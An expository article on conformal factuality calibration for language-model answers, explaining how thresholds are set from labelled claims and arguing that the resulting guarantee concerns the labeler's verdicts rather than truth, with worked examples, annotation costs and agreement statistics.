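# Where correctness labels come from in conformal factuality calibration

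## How labelled claims become a stated probability

Conformal factuality is a statistical method for filtering false statements out of text written by a large language model. The filter splits an answer into short statements, deletes those with the lowest confidence scores, and attaches a probability, say 80%, that no false statements remain. That probability comes from a calibration set made up of earlier answers in which a person or a program has marked each statement correct or incorrect.

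The method comes from *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024), which adapts conformal prediction to text. Conformal prediction is a statistical technique that puts a margin of error around the output of any predictive model. If a weather model predicts 14 degrees, conformal prediction might return the interval from 11 to 17, with the width set so that such intervals contain the true temperature in a chosen share of cases. Text has no obvious interval, so Mohri and Hashimoto treat a sentence as the set of more specific statements that imply it. "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" covers a birth in Hodgenville, Kentucky, and a birth in any other Kentucky town. A vaguer sentence is therefore a wider interval, and deleting claims from an answer widens it further, until an answer with no claims covers everything and cannot be wrong.

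### The procedure

The user chooses an error level α, the permitted probability that an answer keeps at least one claim labelled incorrect. The stated probability is 1 − α.

1. Collect n questions of the kind that the system will face, and let the language model answer them. Split each answer into claims, short statements that a reader can judge one at a time. Mohri and Hashimoto gave this job to GPT-4, the OpenAI model whose answers they were filtering. One of their illustrations begins "Abraham Lincoln, born in Idaho, was the 16th", and it yields separate claims about his birthplace, his office and what he was best known for.
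2. Give every claim a confidence score, a number that is higher for claims more likely to be true.
3. Label every claim correct or incorrect. The labeler, which may be a person or a program, compares the claim with a reference: a text or body of evidence that stands in for the truth.
4. In each answer, find the highest confidence score among the claims labelled incorrect. Call this number r.
5. Sort the n values of r from smallest to largest and take the k-th, where k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉. The brackets mean "round up to a whole number". This value is the threshold.
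6. When a new answer arrives, split it, score its claims, and keep only those that score above the threshold. A language model then merges the retained claims back into prose.

A threshold is safe for an answer if deleting every claim that scores at or below it leaves no claim labelled incorrect. The number r is the lowest safe threshold, or the bottom of the scale if the answer has no incorrect claims. Mohri and Hashimoto define r as the limit of the safe thresholds. *Document Summarization with Conformal Importance Guarantees* (2025) defines the same quantity more directly, as the highest score among the claims that the reference does not support.

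Mohri and Hashimoto keep claims that score at or above the threshold, whereas Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, keep only those strictly above it. The strict rule is cleaner because a threshold set at r then removes the claim whose score defines r. The difference matters only when scores tie, which happens often if the score is a count out of five. Mohri and Hashimoto break ties by adding a little random noise.

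Step 3 requires only one label per claim because Mohri and Hashimoto assume that the merging in step 6 neither adds nor drops content, so the merged text is correct exactly when every claim in it is. Without this assumption, someone would in principle have to check every version of an answer that the filter can produce, one for each place where the threshold might fall. If the merging model adds a fact, no label covers that fact.

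### The theorem and its one condition

Mohri and Hashimoto prove that, if the n calibration answers and the new answer are exchangeable and α is at least 1/(n + 1), then

P(every retained claim in the new answer is correct) ≥ 1 − α,

where "correct" means that the labeler would have labelled the claim so.

The n + 1 answers are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. If they are shuffled, nobody can guess better than by chance which one came last. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, as Shafer and Vovk's *A tutorial on conformal prediction* (2007) explains, but the theorem does not require independence. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, give an example with two variables that can each be 0 or 1. The pairs (0,0) and (1,1) each have probability 1/8, and (0,1) and (1,0) each have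 probability 3/8. The variables are exchangeable because swapping them leaves these probabilities unchanged, but they are not independent because they tend to differ.

The theorem requires whole answers, each with its claims, scores and labels, to be exchangeable. Claims within an answer may depend on each other in any way. For example, a biography with the wrong birth year will often have the wrong age at death too, and the theorem still holds. However, n counts answers, so fifty answers of ten claims each make a calibration set of size 50, even though it contains 500 labelled claims.

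To prove this, let r₁, …, rₙ be the values from the calibration answers and rₙ₊₁ the value of the new answer. The value rₙ₊₁ exists, but we cannot compute it without labelling the new answer. The answers are exchangeable and all n + 1 values are defined in the same way, so the values are exchangeable too. Suppose no two of them are equal.

- There are (n + 1)! possible orders of the values, all equally likely. In n! of them the new value sits in any given position. Its rank is therefore 1, or 2, or any other number up to n + 1, with probability n!/(n + 1)! = 1/(n + 1) each.
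- The new value falls below the k-th smallest calibration value exactly when fewer than k calibration values lie below it, which is to say when its rank is k or less. The probability of that is k/(n + 1).
- Since k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up, k/(n + 1) is at least 1 − α.
- Whenever rₙ₊₁ lies below the threshold, every incorrect claim in the new answer does too, and step 6 deletes them all.

This argument doesn't depend on language, the quality of the model or what the scores mean. Rounding up can push the probability above 1 − α, but by no more than 1/(n + 1) if the values are distinct. If some values are tied, the probability is still at least 1 − α, but it can exceed that upper limit. Answers with no incorrect claims are tied because they all have the lowest possible r. About three quarters of GPT-4's unfiltered answers to the mathematics problems in Mohri and Hashimoto's test had no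 incorrect claims, so a user who asked for 60% there would get a filter that deletes almost nothing and an actual rate near 75%.

The condition sometimes fails in practice. Chen and colleagues, at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, filtered answers written by small open models. They compared thresholds set with 50 answers from the model under test against thresholds set with Mohri and Hashimoto's annotated data, which came from GPT-4. With the GPT-4 data, the share of answers free of incorrect claims could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on competition mathematics. In such cases the calculation still produces a threshold and a stated probability, but the probability is wrong.

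Tuning the scoring rule on the calibration labels also breaks exchangeability, though less obviously. The rule then depends on the calibration answers but not on the new answer, so the calibration values of r are no longer comparable with the new one. The standard remedy, split conformal prediction, is to develop the rule on separate data and leave it unchanged during calibration.

### Nine answers

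For example, a calibration set might contain nine answers whose highest scores among incorrect claims are 0.10, 0.22, 0.31, 0.35, 0.48, 0.55, 0.63, 0.71 and 0.90. For a stated probability of 80%, α = 0.2 and k = ⌈10 × 0.8⌉ = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.71.

Suppose a new answer has five claims, with scores 0.95, 0.84, 0.77, 0.66 and 0.40. The user sees the first three, which score above 0.71. All three are correct if the new answer's own r is below 0.71, and at least one is false if r is above it. The nine calibration values divide the scale into ten slots: below 0.10, between 0.10 and 0.22, and so on up to the slot above 0.90. By the rank argument, the new r is equally likely to fall in any of the ten. Eight of the slots lie below 0.71, so the probability that the user sees no false claims is 8/10, the 80% that the user asked for.

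Other error levels give other thresholds from the same nine answers:

| α | Stated probability | k | Threshold | Actual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 70% | 7 | 0.63 | 70% |
| 0.20 | 80% | 8 | 0.71 | 80% |
| 0.15 | 85% | 9 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 0.10 | 90% | 9 | 0.90 | 90% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 10 | none | every answer is empty |

The last row shows why the formula uses n + 1. A tenth answer exceeds the largest of nine others one time in ten, so a threshold at the largest of the nine values, 0.90, supports a stated probability of at most 90%, even though it covers all the calibration data. For 95%, the formula requires the tenth-smallest of nine values, which doesn't exist, so the convention is to set the threshold at infinity, which deletes every claim. A stated probability of 95% needs at least 19 calibration answers, and 99% needs at least 99.

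The 80% is also an average over calibration sets. A different nine answers would have given a slightly more lenient or stricter threshold, and the theorem applies to the whole process of drawing the nine and then the tenth. Mohri and Hashimoto checked this on three sets of 50 questions: biographies, search queries and mathematics problems. They split each set in half at random 1,000 times, fitted the threshold on one half and measured the share of clean answers in the other. On average the share followed the target closely, but it varied from one calibration half to the next, with a standard deviation of about 0.09.

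### What the score does and what the label does

Steps 2 and 3 give every claim a score and a label, which are easy to confuse, particularly when a language model supplies both. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) defines them as separate functions. The scoring function estimates how likely a claim is to be wrong and is used to rank and filter claims. The labelling function compares the claim with the ground-truth answer and decides whether it is correct. In the experiments of Chen and colleagues, both functions could read the same reference text, with gpt-5-nano labelling claims against it and various smaller models scoring them. The system needs scores for every answer it filters, but it uses labels only during calibration. After step 5, the labels affect filtering only through a single number, the threshold.

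The theorem holds even when the score is poor, because its proof uses only the fact that the same rule scores every answer. Mohri and Hashimoto illustrated this by including two scores that ignore content, one drawn at random and one that ranks claims by how early they appear in the answer. The theorem covers these as well as their two serious candidates, which both used GPT-4. In the first, GPT-4 rated its confidence in each claim from 0 to 1. In the second, called frequency scoring, GPT-4 wrote five more answers to the same question and counted how many supported the claim.

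A bad score makes the filter keep fewer claims. Suppose that scores are random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that each answer has ten claims, four of them incorrect. All four incorrect claims score below t with probability t⁴, so for α = 0.2 and a large calibration set, the threshold settles where t⁴ = 0.8, at about 0.946. Only about 5% of claims score higher, whether true or false, and 57% of answers come out empty. The filter still meets its 80% target because an empty answer contains no false claims and so counts as a success. A perfect score would place every incorrect claim at the bottom of the scale, so the filter would delete only those.

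Real scores fall in between. With frequency scoring, Mohri and Hashimoto raised the share of biographies without an incorrect claim from about a quarter to about 80%, and roughly half of the claims survived. The search queries were easier, and filtering removed about a quarter of the claims for a gain of some 15 percentage points. On the mathematics problems, it removed about a tenth for a similar gain. Chen and colleagues found that at high targets, every score they tried retained few of the true claims.

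They also ran an experiment that distinguishes the two kinds of failure. They replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods written by a language model. When the threshold came from unaltered calibration data, the share of clean answers fell well below the target. When they planted falsehoods at the same rate in the calibration answers, the share returned to the target, as the theorem requires, but many more answers came out empty. The scores did not separate the planted claims from the true ones, so the threshold had to rise until few of either remained.

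This drawback arises partly because r is a maximum, so a single false claim with a high score determines the value for its whole answer. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (2026) attributes the basic method's heavy filtering to this sensitivity to the worst case.

Under the same construction, a single label can determine what an answer contributes to the calibration, and so can change the threshold for every later answer. Suppose the answer behind the value 0.71 in the example has five claims. Those scored 0.92, 0.83 and 0.30 are labelled correct, and those scored 0.71 and 0.52 are labelled incorrect. Relabelling the 0.52 claim as correct would leave r at 0.71, but relabelling the 0.71 claim instead would lower r to 0.52. If the 0.92 claim had been labelled incorrect, r would be 0.92 whatever the other four labels were.

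## What a correctness label asserts

A labeler who marks "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" as correct could mean one of three things:

- The claim is true: Lincoln was born in Kentucky.
- A given reference supports the claim: the Wikipedia article on Lincoln, for example, states or implies it.
- This labeler accepts the claim: a particular annotator, or a particular program with a particular prompt, returned the verdict "correct".

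For Lincoln's birthplace, the labeler's verdict, the article and the actual birthplace all agree. For harder claims they can disagree, and the calibration uses only the verdicts. The article and the facts affect the threshold only through their effect on the labeler.

### Correctness as entailment by a reference

Mohri and Hashimoto aim for an output that "is factual and correct" with probability at least 1 − α, but they define correctness as support from a reference. An output y is correct if a reference y* entails it, written y* ⇒ y, which means that anyone who accepts everything in y* must also accept y. For a question with a known answer, y* is that answer. For other questions, they let y* be a whole body of knowledge, such as the Wikipedia pages related to the question or even "all facts accessible via Google".

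Under this definition, a claim can be incorrect without being false. A reference that never mentions Lincoln's shoe size entails no claim about it, so every claim about his shoe size counts as incorrect, including the true one. Rehman and Yeh (2026) used labels of this kind in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, which studies systems that fetch documents and have a language model write an answer from them. They had a language model label each claim as supported, irrelevant, unverifiable or non-factual, and the calibration counted everything except "supported" as incorrect.

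A larger reference omits fewer true claims, but it also contains more contradictions. In classical logic a contradictory set of sentences entails every sentence, so if y* were everything on the searchable web, every claim would be correct. Mohri and Hashimoto avoid this by limiting y* to "facts", but the labeler then has to separate the facts from the rest of the search results. *FactReasoner* (2025), a method for scoring the factuality of long answers, instead says that a source supports a claim if at least one passage in it "undebatably" supports the claim. Under this definition contradictions no longer make every claim correct, though a source with two conflicting passages can now support both a claim and its denial.

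In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) measured the share of claims in model-written biographies that Wikipedia supports. They explicitly assumed that the source does not contradict itself and that nobody could dispute whether it supports a claim. They chose biographies and Wikipedia because these satisfy the assumptions "to a reasonable degree".

Mohri and Hashimoto acknowledge in a footnote that entailment can be ambiguous. They say their guarantee holds for any definition of it, whether the judges are domain experts, crowd workers or an automated fact-checker, as long as the user has a binary entailment oracle. In computer science, an oracle is a black box that answers yes or no to each question, by any method. The proof requires only that the oracle accept the empty output.

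The footnote changes the meaning of "correct" again, from supported by the reference to accepted by the oracle. The reference may be Wikipedia, but the calibration uses the oracle's labels for what Wikipedia supports. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models*, the labelling function can build on a model trained to recognise whether one text implies another. The model gives each claim a support score, and a fixed cut-off, β, determines whether the claim is labelled correct. Changing β can therefore change which claims are labelled correct, even if the answer and the reference stay the same.

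### From the verdicts to the world

The route from labels to a statement about false claims has five lines.

1. The calibration answers and the new answer are exchangeable, each taken with its claims, its scores and the labels that this labeler gives.
2. The threshold is the k-th smallest r, computed from those labels.
3. Therefore, the probability that the new answer keeps a claim that this labeler would reject is at most α.
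4. Whatever this labeler accepts is true.
5. Therefore, the probability that the new answer keeps a false claim is at most α.

The theorem in the previous section supports the argument only up to line 3. Line 4, the accuracy premise, is a separate claim about the labeler, and the conformal method provides no evidence for or against it. More calibration data doesn't help either. Labelling ten thousand answers against a mistaken page, rather than fifty, gives a steadier threshold, but the threshold still reflects the page's mistake.

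The "would" in line 3 matters because nobody labels the new answer. Line 3 describes what the original labeler would have decided, whether that was a panel of annotators who have since dispersed or one version of a language model. Rehman and Yeh used a fixed snapshot of GPT-4o-mini so that others could reproduce their experiments, and their guarantee concerns that snapshot's verdicts.

Line 5 needs only part of the accuracy premise, that the labeler accepts no false claims. Rejecting some true claims can raise r but never lower it, so the filter can only become stricter and line 5 still follows. If the labeler accepts some false claims, the probability in line 5 can exceed α by up to the probability that the filter keeps one of them.

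The accuracy premise assumes that the reference supports every claim the labeler accepts, and that every claim the reference supports is true. It can fail because a careless annotator accepts an unsupported claim, or because the encyclopedia used as the reference contains an error, which better annotation would not correct.

Mohri and Hashimoto don't need the premise as long as "correct" means only what they define it to mean. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025), which extends the method to chains of reasoning, defines the ground truth as the claims "we assume to be valid" and suggests using Wikipedia or a mathematics textbook. Rehman and Yeh list "annotation-correctness" as an assumption alongside exchangeability and warn that systematic labeling errors can weaken the practical meaning of the target.

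Chen and colleagues make a narrower assumption, that the retrieved text contains or implies the true answer. A reference can meet this assumption and still contain a false sentence, yet they write the guarantee as a probability that every retained claim "is factual".

The usual experiments can't test the accuracy premise. Rehman and Yeh labelled the answers to 60 questions for each combination of model and dataset, split them into 30 for calibration and 30 for testing, and repeated the split 100 times. At a target of 95%, the share of test answers with only supported claims averaged between 95.8% and 97.2%, depending on the combination. The same model labelled the calibration and test answers. The result is good evidence for line 3, but a labeler that consistently accepted the same falsehoods could have produced the same figures.

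### Four kinds of claim

Min and colleagues examined 30 claims that their annotators had marked "Not-supported" in biographies by PerplexityAI, a language model connected to a search engine. Seven contained errors that could be found only by reading the whole page, often because Wikipedia lacked something that it should have mentioned if the claim were true. One such claim was that the actress Julia Faye appeared in the 1934 film *Cleopatra*. Neither her page nor the film's mentions the other, which is decent evidence against the claim, since Wikipedia pages tend to list film credits. Another claim, that the actor Kang Ji-hwan has given money to charities, got the same label. His page doesn't mention any donations, but the claim could still be true, since plenty of people give to charity without Wikipedia mentioning it.

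If Kang did give money, the label is a false rejection. It makes the filter stricter than necessary, and the bound on false claims still holds. But someone who reads "labelled incorrect" as "false" will overestimate how often the model invents things.

Three of the 30 labels were annotation errors. In one case, the labeler rejected the claim that the political activist Zamfir Arbore was on the staff of the newspaper *Românul*. Wikipedia confirms the claim on the newspaper's page, though not on Arbore's, so even a perfect encyclopedia would not have prevented the error.

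Another of the biographies contains the false claim that the film *Kick* (2014) brought its director, Sajid Nadiadwala, various awards for a debut director. Wikipedia, the reference, makes the same claim and cites a news article that does not support it, but it also has an accurate table that lists a single award. The annotators marked the claim as not supported. Under the definition in *FactReasoner*, one clearly supporting passage is enough, so a labeler that reads the Wikipedia sentence as clear support has to accept the claim. An automated labeler that retrieved the sentence but not the table would probably accept it too, and would be following its instructions correctly.

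This kind of error directly threatens line 5, and the confidence score is unlikely to catch it. A language model that has learned a falsehood from a popular source tends to repeat it when asked, so frequency scoring, which rewards agreement between answers, will rank it high. The filter then keeps the claim, and the label doesn't count it as an error.

A correctness label can be wrong because the reference is out of date. Mohri and Hashimoto used Natural Questions as one of their datasets, as did Rehman and Yeh. It dates from 2019 and pairs real search queries with Wikipedia pages. Suppose one query asks who runs a company that has since changed its chief executive. A labeler who compares claims with the 2019 page will wrongly accept the former chief executive's name and reject the current one's.

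The exchangeability and accuracy premises can also come into conflict over time. If the labeler always consults the 2019 page, it judges old and new answers by the same rule, so exchangeability can hold for years while the labels become less accurate. If it consults the current page, each label is more likely to be true, but labels from different years no longer follow the same rule. A model with fixed knowledge will then have more of its claims rejected each year, and the old threshold will be too lenient.

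A correctness label can record a judgment that a claim is supported by a reference answer that a language model wrote. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) tests an extension of conformal factuality on medical questions from a public benchmark. The researchers treated the benchmark's answer to each question as the ground truth. In K-QA, one of the benchmark's four parts, physicians wrote the answers to 201 of 1,077 questions, and a language model wrote the rest. Cherian and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo answer the questions and GPT-4o split its answers into claims. GPT-3.5-Turbo then judged whether each claim was "substantiated by the pseudo-ground-truth response".

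For the model-written references, "correct" means that GPT-3.5-Turbo found one of its own claims in another language model's answer. That answer is short, so it omits many true claims, which are then falsely rejected. False acceptances arise where both models make the same mistake, which is plausible for models that learned from much of the same text. Cherian and colleagues put "ground-truth" in quotation marks when they describe these labels, but when they introduce their method, they write that outputs with a claimed probability between 70 and 80% will be "*actually* factual" that often.

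### Truth without a labeler

The obvious objection is that nobody has access to truth except through some labeler. To declare Wikipedia wrong about *Kick*, Min and colleagues had to consult another reference that they, as labelers, accepted. If every comparison between a label and the world is a comparison between two labels, then line 5 looks like line 3 with a more respected labeler, and the accuracy premise adds nothing that anyone could check.

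The objection is right that no labeler is final, but some labelers are still better than others. People can compare a labeler with a more careful procedure and see what explains each difference. The statement about Nadiadwala's awards carried a citation, and Min and colleagues compared the statement with the cited article. The annotator who rejected the claim about *Românul* had missed a page, and anyone who looks at that page can see the mistake. In both cases the more careful procedure used everything the original labeler had seen, plus further evidence. That procedure can also be wrong, and a still more careful one can show that.

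Mohri and Hashimoto's practice supports this reply. Their footnote allows crowd workers to serve as an oracle, but when they examined earlier crowd-labelled data they found "extensive errors" and decided to label the answers themselves with the help of Google. If a label meant only that the labeler accepted the claim, a crowd worker who answered sincerely could not have made an error.

The reply works well for dates, prizes and staff lists, which make up much of a biography, but less well for claims that careful people still dispute after seeing all the evidence.

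### Whether a guarantee about the labeler is enough

The case for stopping at line 3 is that calibration data contain only verdicts, so a proof from such data can only be about verdicts. Because the theorem assumes nothing about the labeler, anyone can supply their own. A hospital that has its pharmacists label the calibration answers gets a bound on how often its pharmacists would object to a filtered answer, which is close to what the hospital wants to know. If it later finds better pharmacists, it can relabel and recalibrate without changing the theorem.

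Min and colleagues go further and argue that support by a source is the right target. In their view, a statement's truthfulness should depend on a source that its users trust, because sources often conflict and no single global truth is available to settle the matter. This is plainly right for some tasks. A lawyer who asks for a summary of a contract wants only claims that the contract supports, so a true remark about contract law in general would be an error.

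Ordinary measurements also depend on the instrument. A conformal interval for tomorrow's temperature comes with a guarantee about the weather station's reading. If the thermometer reads two degrees high, the interval will be two degrees too high as well, but few people would call the forecast dishonest.

However, the stated probability does not by itself indicate how good the labeler is. Consider a labeler that accepts every claim. It satisfies the footnote's condition because it also accepts the empty output. No calibration answer then contains a claim labeled incorrect, so every r takes its lowest value and the filter deletes nothing. Line 3 holds because this labeler would never reject a retained claim, and the user may be told "95%" about an answer full of false claims. A labeler that flips a coin also satisfies the theorem, although the filter will be very strict. Nobody would use either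 labeler on purpose, but the user would see the same "95%" whether the labels came from one of them or from a panel of physicians.

The thermometer comparison also leaves out that a labeler may be checked less than a thermometer and share more mistakes with the model being evaluated. Manufacturers check thermometers against better ones and publish the error, and a thermometer doesn't share its mistakes with the forecasting model. In *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, Rehman and Yeh (2026) extended their earlier study to systems in which the model decides when to search again. They describe the outcome as "factual support", which is more careful than "truth". But each model family split its own answers into claims and labelled them, and the paper's list of limitations doesn't mention label error. Few users would guess that the resulting bound, though real, covers how often GPT-6 Luna,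 for example, would reject claims that it wrote itself.

Both cases are sound because they address different questions. Line 3 is enough for a user whose standard is the reference itself, as with the contract, if the labeler reads the reference accurately. A patient who asks about a drug wants to know whether a claim about it is true, and a benchmark's stored answer is only evidence of that. For the patient, a number that stops at line 3 needs to come with the labeler's name and some measure of the labeler's errors.

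Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas (2026), in *IntroConformal*, come closer to this than most. They filter claims that models make about images, and they control the average share of unsupported claims instead of the chance of having any. They state as a limitation that the guarantee is relative to the calibration labels, not to human ground truth. GPT-5.4 gave the labels on two of their three tasks, and they report that one person's judgments agreed with its labels on 86% of 372 claims.

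On the remaining task, they flipped some of the calibration labels at random and found that the filter only became stricter. They warn that a systematic bias could instead make the threshold too permissive. To measure the effect of the flips, they compared the filtered output with GPT-4o's original labels, which they call "the true labels".

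## Claims labelled by people

Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their calibration data by hand, using the first 50 inputs from each of three datasets: names from Min and colleagues' biography set, search queries from Natural Questions, and problems from the MATH benchmark. They labelled every claim in GPT-4's answers as Factual, Subjective, Unverifiable or False, and used Google to check their judgments. For calibration they counted Factual and Subjective claims as correct and the rest as incorrect, though the subjective and unverifiable claims could arguably be sorted differently.

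They decided against using crowd workers, people who do small paid tasks online, because of errors, but they don't give the error rate. They also report no second opinion on any of their own labels, so their data can't show how much more accurate they were than the crowd workers.

### Authors with a search engine

Researchers who label their own data understand what the labels are for, but they also have a stake in the result. If the target is 80% and only 74% of the filtered answers turn out clean, they could recheck the doubtful claims that lowered the figure and find good reasons to accept a few. Mohri and Hashimoto prevented this by finishing all the labels before they ran any experiments.

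GPT-4's confidence scores may still have influenced the labels. Mohri and Hashimoto's prompt made GPT-4 return each claim with its confidence in it, and they don't say whether they hid the scores during labeling. A labeler who saw them before checking the claims might check less carefully when a score was near 1. Labeling errors on those claims do the most harm, because the highest-scoring incorrect claim sets r.

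Labelling by hand also kept the data small. In their test, only 25 answers set each threshold. The share of clean answers had a standard deviation of about 0.09, which is close to the theoretical value for so few answers. If the target is 80% and all values of r differ, the threshold is the 21st smallest of the 25 values. The true share of clean answers at that threshold then varies between calibration sets with a standard deviation of 0.08. Measuring the share on only 25 test answers adds about as much noise again, which brings the total standard deviation to 0.11. At a target of 90%, the total is 0.07.

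Someone who calibrates once and keeps the threshold still has the noise from the calibration sample, though not from the test sample. With 25 calibration answers, a stated 80% could easily be 73% or 88% in reality. The standard deviation of the true rate falls to about 0.055 with 50 calibration answers and 0.018 with 500.

Each answer also has a lot of influence in a small set. Changing any number of labels within one answer moves the threshold by at most one place in the sorted list of r values, but with 25 answers, one place corresponds to 1/26, or about four percentage points of stated probability.

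### Freelancers with an encyclopedia

Min and colleagues hired freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them $15 to $25 an hour. One group corrected the claims that InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, had extracted from the biographies, splitting them further in 18% of cases and merging them in 34%. A second group labelled the claims. Its members listed fact-checking as their expertise and had passed a two-hour qualification test, so they were more skilled than ordinary crowd workers, though not specialists in any subject.

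Annotators gave each claim in a biography one of three labels. They marked a claim "Irrelevant" if it had nothing to do with the person or only elaborated on an earlier unsupported claim. They checked all other claims against the English Wikipedia and marked them "Supported" or "Not-supported". "Not-supported" covered both claims that Wikipedia contradicts and claims that it doesn't mention. Each task contained three biographies of the same person, one from each model under study, because this saved time overall.

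Labelling cost $4 per biography. The average biography had 26 to 41 claims, depending on the model, so each claim cost 10 to 15 cents. At the hourly rates above, $4 pays for 10 to 16 minutes of work, or roughly half a minute or less per claim. That is enough time to find a birth date on a page that is already open, but not to search several pages for one film credit.

A second freelancer labelled 10% of the tasks. On those tasks, the two freelancers agreed on 96% of claims from InstructGPT, 90% from ChatGPT and 88% from PerplexityAI.

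Min and colleagues also sorted the disagreements by cause. About 70% concerned claims on which reasonable people could differ, 21% were plain mistakes, and in 5% the annotators had confused two people with similar names. One mistake concerned the claim that the cricketer Jack Leach bats left-handed, which Wikipedia confirms only in a table on the England team's page. The error over Zamfir Arbore's newspaper job also happened because the evidence was on a page about something else.

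Even a perfect search of Wikipedia would have missed some true claims. Min and colleagues checked 30 of ChatGPT's claims about little-known people, none supported by Wikipedia, against the whole web. Three were true, including one that gave the title of a memoir by Hibo Wardere, which they found on Google Books. Mohri and Hashimoto, who labeled claims using Google, could have accepted all three. Two careful labelers can therefore give the same biography different values of r if one checks it against a larger reference.

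### Professional annotators and doctors

More recent studies put far more work into labelling each claim. Niwa, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers*, collected answers from eleven language models to 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Three native Japanese speakers from a professional annotation company each labelled all 1,952 claims, using up to ten web pages per claim. The researchers had gathered these pages in advance from 1,397 approved domains, which included government offices, universities, newspapers and listed companies but not two fact-checking sites whose articles might reveal the verdict.

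The labelling took 294 hours, about three minutes per label. It cost about $14,600, which is $2.50 per label or $7.50 for a claim with three labels. The annotators could not settle 29% of the claims. An example of such a claim in their instructions is that the baseball player Ohtani was born at 21:03 on 5 July 1994. Niwa and colleagues excluded PDF files, which official sources often publish, because reading documents of dozens of pages would have been too expensive.

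In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (Jung, Diniz and colleagues, 2026), two physicians compared claims in model-written conclusions with systematic reviews from Cochrane, an organisation that summarises the evidence on medical treatments. They labelled each claim as supported, not supported or contradicted, and a third physician settled their disagreements. Each label took about six minutes. The two physicians agreed on 69% of claims, compared with 88 to 96% for the freelancers.

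The doctors had a harder task than the freelancers, so their disagreements don't show that they are worse labelers. A labeler can check a birth year in a biography directly against the page, but may have to judge whether a review's more cautious wording supports a medical conclusion that a treatment "probably" reduces pain in some patients. The doctors also had to separate contradicted claims from unsupported ones. Calibration would count both as incorrect, so some of their disagreements would not affect it.

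These figures give a rough idea of what it costs to label a calibration set. Fifty answers with 34 claims each, the average in Min and colleagues' data, contain 1,700 claims:

| Study | Labeler | Per label | One label for each of 1,700 claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Min and colleagues | Freelance fact-checker | about 12 cents | about $200 |
| Niwa and colleagues | Professional annotator | $2.50, 3 minutes | about $4,250, 85 hours |
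| Jung and colleagues | Physician | 6 minutes | 170 hours |

Specialists can cost much more. *Metric Match* (2026) cites earlier work that puts the cost of labelling by expert oncologists at up to $500 an hour. At that rate, 170 hours would cost $85,000. The table doesn't show what each group would charge for the same work, because the studies' claims also differ in difficulty.

### Agreement and Cohen's kappa

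The percentages above are raw agreement, the share of claims that two labelers labeled the same way. Raw agreement depends heavily on how common each label is. If 94% of claims are true, two people who mark nearly every claim as true will agree most of the time, even if neither can recognise a false claim.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Let p₀ be the raw agreement and pₑ the agreement expected if each labeler kept the same overall share of each label but assigned the labels at random. Then

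κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. For example, suppose that labelers A and B judge the same 100 claims:

| | B: correct | B: incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| A: correct | 90 | 4 |
| A: incorrect | 4 | 2 |

The two annotators agree on 92 of the 100 claims, so p₀ = 0.92. Each marks 94% of claims correct, so by chance both would say "correct" with probability 0.94 × 0.94 = 0.8836 and both would say "incorrect" with probability 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.0036. Adding these gives pₑ = 0.8872, so κ = 0.0328 / 0.1128 ≈ 0.29. If the 92 agreements had been 46 of each kind, with the same eight disagreements, pₑ would be 0.5 and κ would be 0.84.

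The two physicians in Jung and colleagues' study had a raw agreement of only 69%, but their kappa was 0.52, well above that of A and B. The freelancers' agreement falls less than A and B's after correction for chance because their labels were more evenly spread. If both freelancers used the three labels in the proportions found in the whole dataset, their kappa would be about 0.93 for InstructGPT, 0.82 for ChatGPT and 0.73 for PerplexityAI.

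Some statisticians think kappa overcorrects when one label dominates. Jung and colleagues therefore also report Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently and which they describe as robust to skewed labels. For two labels, it replaces pₑ with 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of claims marked correct. For the 100 claims in the example, this is 0.1128 and AC1 is 0.91, compared with a raw agreement of 0.92 and a kappa of 0.29.

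The low number is more useful for calibration, because the value r depends on which claims are labelled incorrect, and A and B agree on only two of the ten claims that at least one of them rejects. Suppose the 100 claims come from ten answers of ten claims each, the eight disputed claims are in eight different answers, and the two claims that both reject are in the other two. For eight of the ten answers, A and B then disagree about whether the answer contains an incorrect claim, even though they agree on 92% of the claims.

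That arrangement is the worst case, but long answers produce a similar effect even if disagreements occur independently. At the rates Min and colleagues found, about a third of InstructGPT's biographies would then have no disputed claims, compared with about one in 200 of PerplexityAI's, which are longer.

Agreement also puts only a lower limit on error. Leaving aside debatable claims, at least one labeler is wrong whenever two disagree, so 88% agreement implies an average error rate of at least 6%. The actual rate could be higher, because two labelers who read the same mistaken page can give the same wrong label.

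### Mistakes that labelers make

Failed searches mostly lead to false rejections, which only make the filter stricter. Fatigue and trust in fluent writing are more dangerous because they can make a labeler accept a false claim without checking it.

Some evidence suggests that people misjudge factual accuracy. *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared human annotators with language models that could use outside tools to check facts. On pairs of long factual answers, the models' choices matched the reference verdicts more often than the humans' did. The study's explanation, that time limits and fatigue affected the humans, is a conjecture. The study also cites Hosking and colleagues, who found that an answer's assertiveness can skew how many factual errors people perceive in it.

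Splitting an answer into claims should reduce the effect of tone on labels, since "it is well established that the drug works" becomes "the drug works". Splitting doesn't remove the effect if labelers still see the original answer. Niwa and colleagues' annotators read the full answer before judging each claim, partly because they needed it to fill in subjects missing from the claims.

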